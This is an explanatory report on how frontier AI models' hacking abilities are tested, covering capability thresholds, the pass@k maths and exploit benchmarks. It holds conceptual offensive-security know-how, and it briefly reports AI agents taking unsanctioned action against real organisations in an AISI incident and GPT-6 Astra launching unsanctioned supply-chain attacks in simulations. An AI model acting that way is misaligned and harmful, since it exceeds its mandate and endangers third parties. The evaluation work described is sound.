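# Cyber-risk evaluations of frontier coding models

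## What a cyber-risk evaluation is and the terms it uses

A cyber-risk evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests that measures how far the model could carry out a cyberattack or help a person carry one out. The models tested are general-purpose language models that write software well, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Developers use the results to decide what a released model may do and who may use it, and governments use them to warn organisations whose systems need repair. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its tests began with questions put to a chatbot and now include simulated break-ins of several dozen steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's report on a model that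 Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### An attack from start to finish

An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. A chain of dental clinics takes bookings through a web page, where patients can upload a picture of their insurance card. The program that reads the picture mishandles one unusual kind of file. The clinics installed this third-party program years ago, as did thousands of other businesses.

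The flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness in software or in how someone has set it up that lets a person do what they should not be able to do. It harms nobody until an attacker builds a file that takes advantage of the mishandling. That file is an exploit, which is working code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A weak exploit only crashes the booking page, while the strongest usually gives the attacker arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code they like on the clinics' server. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ranks this as the most severe outcome of exploit development.

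If the makers of the picture-reading program do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day vulnerability, and the clinics have no fix to install. After disclosure it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since the makers learned of the flaw or published it. N-days remain dangerous because many organisations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker can study the published fix to find the flaw.

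The booking server holds no patient records, so the attacker uses it to reach other machines in the clinics' network. On one of them, an employee has left a password in an unprotected file. This is also a vulnerability, this time in configuration. The password gives access to a file server, and an account on that server gives access to the records database, so the attacker can copy the records out. Security specialists call this progress from machine to machine lateral movement.

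### From the story to a test

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) tests one part of such an attack. Testers might put the booking page on a separate machine and hide a short string, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. Whoever produces the string has solved the challenge. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a multi-step attack is possible. AISI built its ranges because even its hardest CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation", whereas real attackers chain dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks.

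Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four main parts of a test, whatever its size: a target isolated from other systems, some starting information, a set of tools and a grader. The starting information strongly affects the difficulty. A model given only the source code faces a zero-day problem, while a model given a description of the flaw or a copy of the patch faces an easier N-day problem. Graders usually check the outcome rather than the method, because nobody can list every way into a system in advance.

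A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command. This software is called the scaffold, and a model that acts through tools in such a loop is called an agent. Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. The token budget is the most tokens a model may process or produce in one attempt. Budgets vary widely, even within one institute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for the single tasks that track progress over time, and up to 100 million for the ranges. AISI acknowledges that the low limit and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the scaffold and the budget that produced it.

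### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker needs to both find vulnerabilities and exploit them. These are separate skills, but public argument about AI models often treats them as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes between them. Discovery means searching software for weaknesses, while exploit development means turning a known weakness into something an attacker can use.

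Epoch AI's verdict on Mythos Preview depended on this distinction. It judged the model a clear advance in exploit development but was much less sure about discovery. Organisations with early access reported a surge of newly found flaws, but they were searching with the help of a programme worth up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The two skills do support each other, though. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is part of the reason Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

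A model that scores zero on running unauthorised code may have found the flaw, triggered it reliably and failed only to exploit it, or it may have found nothing. A pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish these cases, so Yan recommends partial credit for each stage: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and reaching an attacker's goal such as copying out data. Tests can also start at different stages. The benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered mostly measure exploit-building, and several give the agent a description of the flaw, so a high score on one of those is not evidence that the model can find flaws itself.

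### Why testers examine coding models

Finding and exploiting software flaws is largely work that programmers already do. To find a flaw, someone reads unfamiliar code and looks for assumptions that can fail. To exploit it, they write a small program, run it, read the error message and try again. One would therefore expect a model that gets better at debugging to get better at this too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards the cyber abilities of recent models as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI also observes that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing at a similar pace in cybersecurity and in software engineering, which it calls a related but broader skill. This is consistent with the by-product explanation but doesn't prove it, because developers may also train models on security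 tasks.

If AISI is right, a developer cannot remove a model's hacking risk just by leaving hacking out of its training, and every markedly better coding model needs a new test, even if nobody meant it for security work. Most developers would not want to remove the skill anyway. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists faster discovery and repair of vulnerabilities among the benefits of frontier AI, and lower barriers for attackers among the dangers. People in the field call such an ability dual-use.

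### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

An agent can fail a task and then solve it on the next try with nothing changed, so testers run each task several times. They can report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is never lower than pass@1.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, give a way to estimate it. Run n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then

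pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success at all. For a whole set of tasks, one averages the result over the tasks.

If an agent solves a challenge in 2 of 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the attempts, and C(14, 12) = 91 of those ways include no success. The chance of no success is therefore 91/1,820, or 5%, and pass@12 is 95%. The 5% can also be calculated as the chance that both successes are among the 4 attempts left out, which is 4/16 × 3/15.

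Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.125)^12, which gives about 80%, is biased and comes out too low on average. It treats the measured 12.5% as the agent's exact success rate, but an underestimate of that rate lowers the answer by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

Even the correct formula gives noisy estimates when n is small. With 16 runs, a single lucky success can raise a task's estimated pass@12 from zero to 75%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, which is practical for short Python functions but much less practical for an attack that uses 100 million tokens.

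Developers and institutes report different figures. OpenAI has run 16 attempts at each of its CTF challenges and published pass@12, while AISI's CTF results are pass@1, according to Epoch AI's list of benchmarks. The same agent could therefore score 95% in one publication and 12.5% in another. Pass@k is more informative if the attacker can retry cheaply and unnoticed, while pass@1 is more informative if the first failure would set off an alarm.

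### Capability, propensity and risk

All these scores are about capability, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes as what a system can do, in contrast to propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that refuses to write an exploit has not tried, so its refusal is not evidence that it can't write one.

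Testers who want to measure capability remove the model's refusals as far as they can. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, along with the filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what a released model will do. In a joint test in July 2026, CAISI and AISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models they used for comparison. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, describes similar "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some filters disabled. A verified success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but even under these conditions a failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor or the budget too small.

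Propensity needs a different kind of test from capability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. They point out that more capability raises the chance of success, whereas too much or too little of a tendency can do harm. For example, an agent that a company sets to probe its own network may give up at the first password prompt if it is too cautious, or attack machines that belong to someone else if it is too bold. To measure that kind of boldness, testers watch whether the agent attempts an attack it was not told to make. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models, which testers could not have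 predicted from a capability score alone.

Risk is broader than either, because it depends on capability combined with who has access to the model, what they intend and how well their targets defend themselves. The joint test by CAISI and AISI shows why a less capable model is not necessarily less risky. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed well below the strongest American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Such a model is more useful to some attackers than a stronger one they can't obtain. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself "when directed to do so and given initial network access", though the simulated network in the test had no active defenders.

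### Who runs the tests, and in what order

Developers test their own models first, because they have them before anyone else. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model, as Anthropic (2026) did for Claude Mythos Preview. One reason to want outside testers is that developers have a product to sell. The main government testers are AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Specialist security firms also work with developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the firm's tests of that model with OpenAI on single tasks, multi-stage scenarios and real products with no planted flaw. Two evaluations that agree may rest partly on the same tests, because the evaluators are not fully separate. Irregular helped build AISI's advanced CTF tasks, as The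 Decoder reports, and Epoch AI found results from Irregular's scenario benchmark in publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

In a typical evaluation, the developer first decides what level of ability would call for stronger protection. Testers choose tasks, which may be single puzzles, simulated networks or current real-world software. They set the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts, isolate the agent from systems outside the test, and run it. They then check that the successes are genuine, compare the scores with those of earlier models and judge what the scores imply for real, defended targets. They also attack the safeguards of the product that customers will use, and the developer decides who gets access to what. The Frontier Model Forum groups this work into thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and mitigation assessments. Testers may have to repeat much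 of it sooner than they expect. For example, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and that version completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had failed.

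## Setting the capability level that would count as dangerous

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits, before testing, to stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, introduced the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy of this kind.

A developer that sets the level only after seeing the scores can find a reason to put it just above them, especially if it has a launch date to keep. Safeguards also take time to build, so the developer would start on them too late. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their score on a capture-the-flag exercise from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High, the lower of its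 two danger levels. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### From a threat model to a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they lack today and what an AI model could supply. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the steps. A company typically begins with the worst outcomes, using precedents such as the destructive NotPetya malware. It then writes scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage. It breaks each attack into a series of steps, called a kill chain, and looks for those where such attackers usually get stuck, because help from an AI model matters most there.

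Amazon's threshold, which the Forum reprints, assumes a moderately skilled attacker who has roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations and cannot find new, high-value vulnerabilities or automate their exploitation. A model crosses the threshold if it materially helps this attacker do that work, beyond what public research and tools already offer. Without this comparison, a model that only repeated what a search engine finds could count as dangerous.

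Companies also have to decide how much harm a model must be able to cause before it counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The theft of patient records from a chain of dental clinics would be a serious crime but would fall far below that level. OpenAI's thresholds therefore describe abilities that could cause harm on a national scale or greatly multiply ordinary attacks.

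Most developers base their thresholds on capabilities, as a compromise between two alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An estimate of the risk itself would be the most direct threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such estimates too uncertain to apply reliably.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle that now keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. A model can do this in two ways: it can automate end-to-end operations against targets that are "reasonably hardened", or it can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that would be useful in a real attack. An end-to-end operation covers the whole attack, from first studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and a hardened target is one whose owners have worked to secure it. The main concern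 at this level is that familiar kinds of attack could become far more numerous. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human stepping in.
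- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The conditions cover different abilities. A model might exploit many programs in a laboratory but fail to navigate a company's network. Another might carry out a new kind of attack using stolen passwords and no zero-day. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying both conditions in September.

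The Frontier Model Forum finds two concerns behind most of its members' cyber thresholds: that a model could enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out whole attacks by itself. OpenAI's definitions mainly concern autonomous attacks, as do two of the three outcomes in Meta's framework, as the Forum listed them in January 2026. Meta's Cyber 1 is the automated compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practices such as installing every patch and requiring multi-factor login. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams at scale, which could come from people using a model or from a model acting alone.

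Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". It concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model reaches the threshold when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if rival models are equally helpful. DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable.

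Anthropic's main safety policy no longer has a cyber threshold. The wording that the Forum recorded in January 2026 covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. That framework sorts capabilities into tiers and contains the standard for judging Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

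Few of these thresholds address the attackers who could do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its top level includes models that enable expert, well-funded attackers to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

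No single test covers "many hardened real-world critical systems", so testers rely on simpler tasks. Suppose that anyone able to break into a well-defended company network could also break into a poorly defended practice machine. If a model fails on the practice machine after testers have done their best to help it, they can assume it would fail on the network too. A model that succeeds may still be unable to break into the network, so an easy test can rule out a danger but can hardly ever confirm one. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails one may still be dangerous.

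This reasoning holds only if the easy task is a necessary step toward the dangerous one and the model really tried. It also needs a margin, because users may find a better scaffold after the tests, or the developer may improve the model. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the dangerous level, early enough to cover the time until the next full assessment. Anthropic's May 2025 policy similarly allowed a release under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds.

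Developers have no simple rule for judging models that pass the easy tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to combine several kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities as strong indicators: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. Each counts if the model does significantly better than other available resources. But the Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

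The developer must then decide what to do while it is unsure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the rating only in September. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. If a model instead counted as safe until proven dangerous, it would have weaker protection while the evidence remained unclear.

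### A modest case: Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows the whole procedure on a small scale. Meta wanted to release Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The testers asked whether it had the abilities needed for Cyber 1 or Cyber 2, and whether releasing it would add to the risk from open models already available. They compared it with three of these models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

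All four models answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous cyber knowledge. They then worked as agents, with only two basic tools for running commands and code, on three sets of tasks: 40 public CTFs from the Cybench collection, ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, and 12 private exploit-writing challenges. Meta reported pass@10 for these tasks and allowed 15 minutes for each attempt.

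| Model | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Cybench CTFs solved (of 40) | Practice machines compromised (of 10) | Exploit challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 | 2 |

Meta concluded that Code World Model was comparable to the other open models or weaker, rated its risk "moderate" and released it.

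This conclusion rests on two arguments, one stronger than the other. The results on the practice machines support the claim that the model could not carry out Cyber 1. The testers told the agents what kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to take. Whenever an agent failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it continue. Even so, no model fully compromised a single machine, and Code World Model completed only 41% of the steps on average. A model that needs this much help is very unlikely to take over a well-protected company network by itself.

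The comparison with other open models supports the claim that the release would not make matters much worse, but not that the existing level of risk is acceptable. If every developer reasoned this way, each release could be slightly stronger than the last and become part of the baseline for the next. Anthropic is more suspicious of such arguments. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' models, the risk report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the usual executives.

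Meta lists several gaps in its tests. The most important is that it did no malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to remove its refusals or strengthen its harmful skills. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is optimistic for a model with public weights, since one expert could retrain it and share the result. Some models also described how to solve a challenge without attempting it, which Meta thinks may be an effect of their safety training. Those failures may have been refusals that fine-tuning could have turned into successes. The missing test weakens the practice-machine argument more than the comparison, because an attacker could fine-tune the other three models too.

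The Cybench results also cast doubt on the idea that easier tasks are a stepping stone to harder ones. Llama 4 Maverick solved none of the medium challenges but 12.5% of the hard ones. Cybench grades difficulty by how quickly human competitors solved each challenge, which does not always match how hard it is for a model. Failure on one easy task is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do harder ones. Failure on all ten guided machines is much better evidence, although Meta never tested the model on a realistic company network of the kind Cyber 1 describes. The verdict is reasonable for a small model that was well behind the frontier, but the same tests could not have cleared a strong one.

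### Words without a measure

The wording of the thresholds matters much more at the frontier. "Many", "hardened" and "critical systems" have no agreed measure. To decide what counts as "many", a tester could count products, versions or manufacturers. A tester could also call a fully patched laptop hardened, or reserve the word for a network with security staff on watch. The Frontier Model Forum reports little consensus on what counts as best practice in security or as "significant" uplift. Experts therefore have to use their own judgment. Astra's rating as Critical, for example, rested on benchmarks and on expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear whether that amounts to "many".

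There are good reasons to keep the threshold somewhat vague. Defences change, so an ability that is exceptional today may be routine in two years, and a list of named targets would soon be out of date. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Developers could also aim to score just below a fixed pass mark. Unlike a pass mark, expert judgement can take account of a near miss or a success that depended on an unrealistic hint.

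The main objection is that these experts usually work for, or answer to, the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's framework, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Vague wording also makes it hard to compare companies, or to show that one has broken its commitment.

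Putting numbers in a threshold has limited benefits. Anthropic uses a numerical threshold for automated AI research, where one test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. It revised that threshold in both April and July 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the numbers let outsiders see what had changed. Developers could make changes to cyber thresholds just as visible without setting a permanent pass mark. Before each round of tests, a developer could publish which targets it will treat as hardened, how many of them it will count as "many", and which results would show that a model is below the threshold. Its experts could still overrule the test results, but they would have to explain why.

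## Testing single hacking skills with puzzles and known vulnerabilities

Once a developer has set a danger level, it needs tasks that measure how close a model is to that level. Most evaluations start with single-skill tests, in which an agent attacks one program or machine and must produce a result that a computer can check. Testers collect these tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets with a scoring rule, so that they can test every new model in the same way.

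Benchmarks differ in the result they require as well as in the information they provide at the start. In an easy test of the picture-reading program on the dental clinics' booking page, the model might only have to produce a file that crashes the program. In a harder test, it might be given that file and have to write an exploit that takes control of the server. Developers publish both kinds of result as cyber capability, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which task it refers to.

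### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a CTF, the agent usually gets some files or the address of a target machine and has to find the flag. The best-known public collection is Cybench, which Meta used to evaluate Code World Model. It has 40 professional-level tasks from four human competitions. Epoch AI notes that its makers chose tasks that were recent in 2024 and varied widely in difficulty. The usual score is the share of tasks solved without hints about the intermediate steps. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the best score at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. These figures are only roughly comparable because many come from developers' own system cards and some cover only part of the 40 tasks.

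OpenAI drew its suite from another public collection, NYU CTF Bench, mostly from the hardest tier. Its models' scores on the suite rose quickly in late 2025, from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had rebuilt the suite's set-up before testing GPT-5, so the scores of older models such as o3 don't belong on the same trend line.

AISI sorts its CTFs into four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It reports the average success rate of single attempts in each tier. One advantage over a single overall score is that the expert tier can still separate models that solve nearly everything in the lower tiers. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. This was the weaker of the two versions that AISI eventually tested. However, recent models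 get up to 2.5 million tokens for a task in the two lower tiers and up to 50 million in the two upper ones, so a model's results in different tiers reflect the budget as well as the difficulty.

Irregular keeps its puzzles private so that models cannot have seen them in training. Its Atomic Challenges each test one basic skill in one of three domains: simulated network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion, which usually means getting past security tools unnoticed. On the hard tasks in an earlier version of the suite, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, though Irregular was also improving its scaffolds during that time. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Irregular also reports Astra's average success rate by domain, which is more informative. Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks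 and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, Astra averaged 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. An overall average would have hidden how little evasion improved, and evasion is the skill an attacker needs most against a target with working defences.

CTFs are a convenient first test because the flag makes grading almost trivial. But the designer of a puzzle plants a flaw and makes sure that someone can reach it, so the agent is searching for a solution that is known to exist. The programs also tend to be small. Real software may run to millions of lines and contain no usable flaw, and an attacker can spend weeks on it without finding out whether there is one.

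### Triggering known flaws in real software

Testers can make the target more realistic by using known flaws in real programs. CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, consists of 40 web applications with known, exploitable flaws. The agent scores 1 if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI used 34 of the applications and gave its agents neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so they had to find it from outside, as they would a zero-day.

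The best agents solved 13% of CVE-Bench's tasks when it first appeared, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). By September 2026, OpenAI considered the benchmark saturated and had stopped using it, along with OpenAI's CTF suite. Lee and Brumley argue that web flaws like those in CVE-Bench test a fairly narrow skill, because exploiting one is essentially a single step. An attack on a browser or an operating system usually requires a chain of steps, each giving the attacker a little more control.

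CyberGym covers the beginning of such a chain. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, most of which let a badly formed input corrupt the program's memory. The agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, which is meant to exclude crashes with other causes. Early agents scored about 20%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports mid-2026 scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

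A two-point gap between models from different companies is too small to rank them, especially as Epoch AI thinks about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Epoch AI also regards the benchmark as nearly saturated. A high score is weaker evidence of hacking skill than the size of the collection suggests, because the agent learns roughly where to look from the description, and a crash by itself gives an attacker no control over the program.

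### Finding the flaw first

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that CyberGym makes the search for vulnerabilities too easy. CyberGym's targets accept input through one narrow entry point, so an agent can keep altering the input until something breaks, without understanding much of the code. The vulnerability descriptions given to the agent sometimes name the faulty function.

Their own benchmark has 344 flaws: 103 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's) and 137 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the source code, a list of places to search, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but no description of the flaw, exact location or example input. The instructions forbid fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. The agent has 90 minutes to produce an input that triggers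 the flaw. A grader runs this input on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions of the program, and a language model then judges from the logs whether the intended flaw caused the crash.

GPT-5.5 did best in the original tests, scoring 58% overall. It solved 77% of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of those in either browser engine. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap to how an input reaches the flaw. A program makes requests to the kernel through a well-documented interface, whereas JavaScript has to get the browser engine into a rare internal state indirectly.

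The time limit strongly affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31% of the tasks, but it ran out of time on 208 of the 344. Among the tasks each model finished, Opus solved a larger share than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. This does not show that Opus is the better model, because the tasks it finished may have been the easier ones.

OpenAI has used an older version of the benchmark, with 183 browser flaws and no Linux tasks, and has replaced the grading with its own. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for Sol on this version. These scores can't be compared with the 58% in the original tests. Even the same model, GPT-5.5, solved 46% of the browser tasks in Lee and colleagues' work but 63% in the figures published at the launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

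SEC-bench Pro is closer to real vulnerability research than CyberGym, but agents are still told that a certain part of the code contains a certain type of flaw. Someone searching for zero-days starts without that information. The task also ends once the agent has triggered the flaw.

### Working without the source code

Attackers often have no source code to read, because companies usually distribute their programs as binaries, the machine code that a computer runs directly. Working out what a binary does is called reverse engineering. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that do not release source code.

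Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests only this skill. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could recognise them. The programs average about 17,000 lines and include network software, games, file compressors, harmless imitation malware and the built-in software of a secure chip. Spence and colleagues turned these programs into 262 binaries by compiling and protecting them in different ways. With each binary, an agent gets standard analysis tools and sometimes other material, such as a player's manual or a partial recording of network traffic. It then gets six tasks that require understanding the program. With the imitation malware, for example, it has to undo the damage without harming the user's own files. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks, but the benchmark also reports the average number completed.

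Protecting binaries against analysis affected the models very differently. Sol's average fell from 4.69 tasks on unprotected binaries to 2.50 on otherwise identical protected ones. Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 to 0.32, while Astra's fell by only 0.10. Testing only unprotected binaries would have made Fable look slightly better than Sol.

Spence and colleagues ran the benchmark in two set-ups. In the public one, all models used the same scaffold, with a step limit and their usual safeguards. Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 binaries, mainly because it often refused the task on safety grounds. It solved 82.3% of those 181, or 57% of all 262 if missing results count as failures. The other set-up removed the safeguards and budget limits and used each company's own scaffold. In that set-up, Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries on a single attempt and 99.2% within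 four.

The 99.2% figure overstates Astra's practical usefulness. The benchmark's private grader can pick out the one correct answer among four, but an analyst with an unfamiliar program would have to work out which one is right. Astra produced both right and wrong answers for 69 of the binaries. Someone building an exploit has less difficulty because they can test each version.

SRE-Bench deliberately excludes finding and exploiting flaws. Its programs are much smaller than the largest commercial products. Of its 19 programs, 16 appear in 16 versions each, so the 262 binaries are not independent tests.

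### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder?

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the agent a known flaw to turn into a working exploit, but they score the agent's work very differently. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, which runs in Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and many server programs. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, even if the flaw has already been disclosed.

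The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, working copies of the program and the usual debugging tools. It does not receive an example input that triggers the flaw. The engine's normal defences stay on, including a sandbox meant to confine the damage from a memory flaw to one region of memory.

Lee and Brumley divide the way to a full exploit into 16 capability flags. Unlike the flag in a CTF, these are not hidden strings but results that the agent must demonstrate:

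- two flags for making the program run the function and the lines that the patch changed
- three for triggering the flaw, as shown by a crash, a memory-error report or a difference in how the vulnerable and repaired versions stop
- four for gaining limited control of memory inside the sandbox
- five for locating, reading and changing memory outside it
- two for taking over the program, first by redirecting what it executes and then by running arbitrary code

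A program checks every flag, without a language model as judge. For the more advanced flags, it sets a challenge with a random answer. For example, it might put a secret number in memory that the agent should not be able to read and require the agent to report it. The agent has to pass three rounds in which the memory layout changes, so an exploit that works only some of the time may get no credit.

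In the original tests, each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns of the agent's loop per attempt. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw in the main set-up, but the ladder shows large differences among them that a simple count of working exploits would not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox for 16 flaws but never escaped it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered five flaws and got no further.

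To turn the flags into a score, a flaw earns full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution. Otherwise it earns the number of different flags demonstrated across all the attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark's score is the average over the 41 flaws. Suppose that a model fully exploits 30 flaws and averages 8 of 16 flags on the other 11. Its score is

(30 × 100% + 11 × 50%) / 41 = 86.6%

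An all-or-nothing rule would give it 30/41, or 73%.

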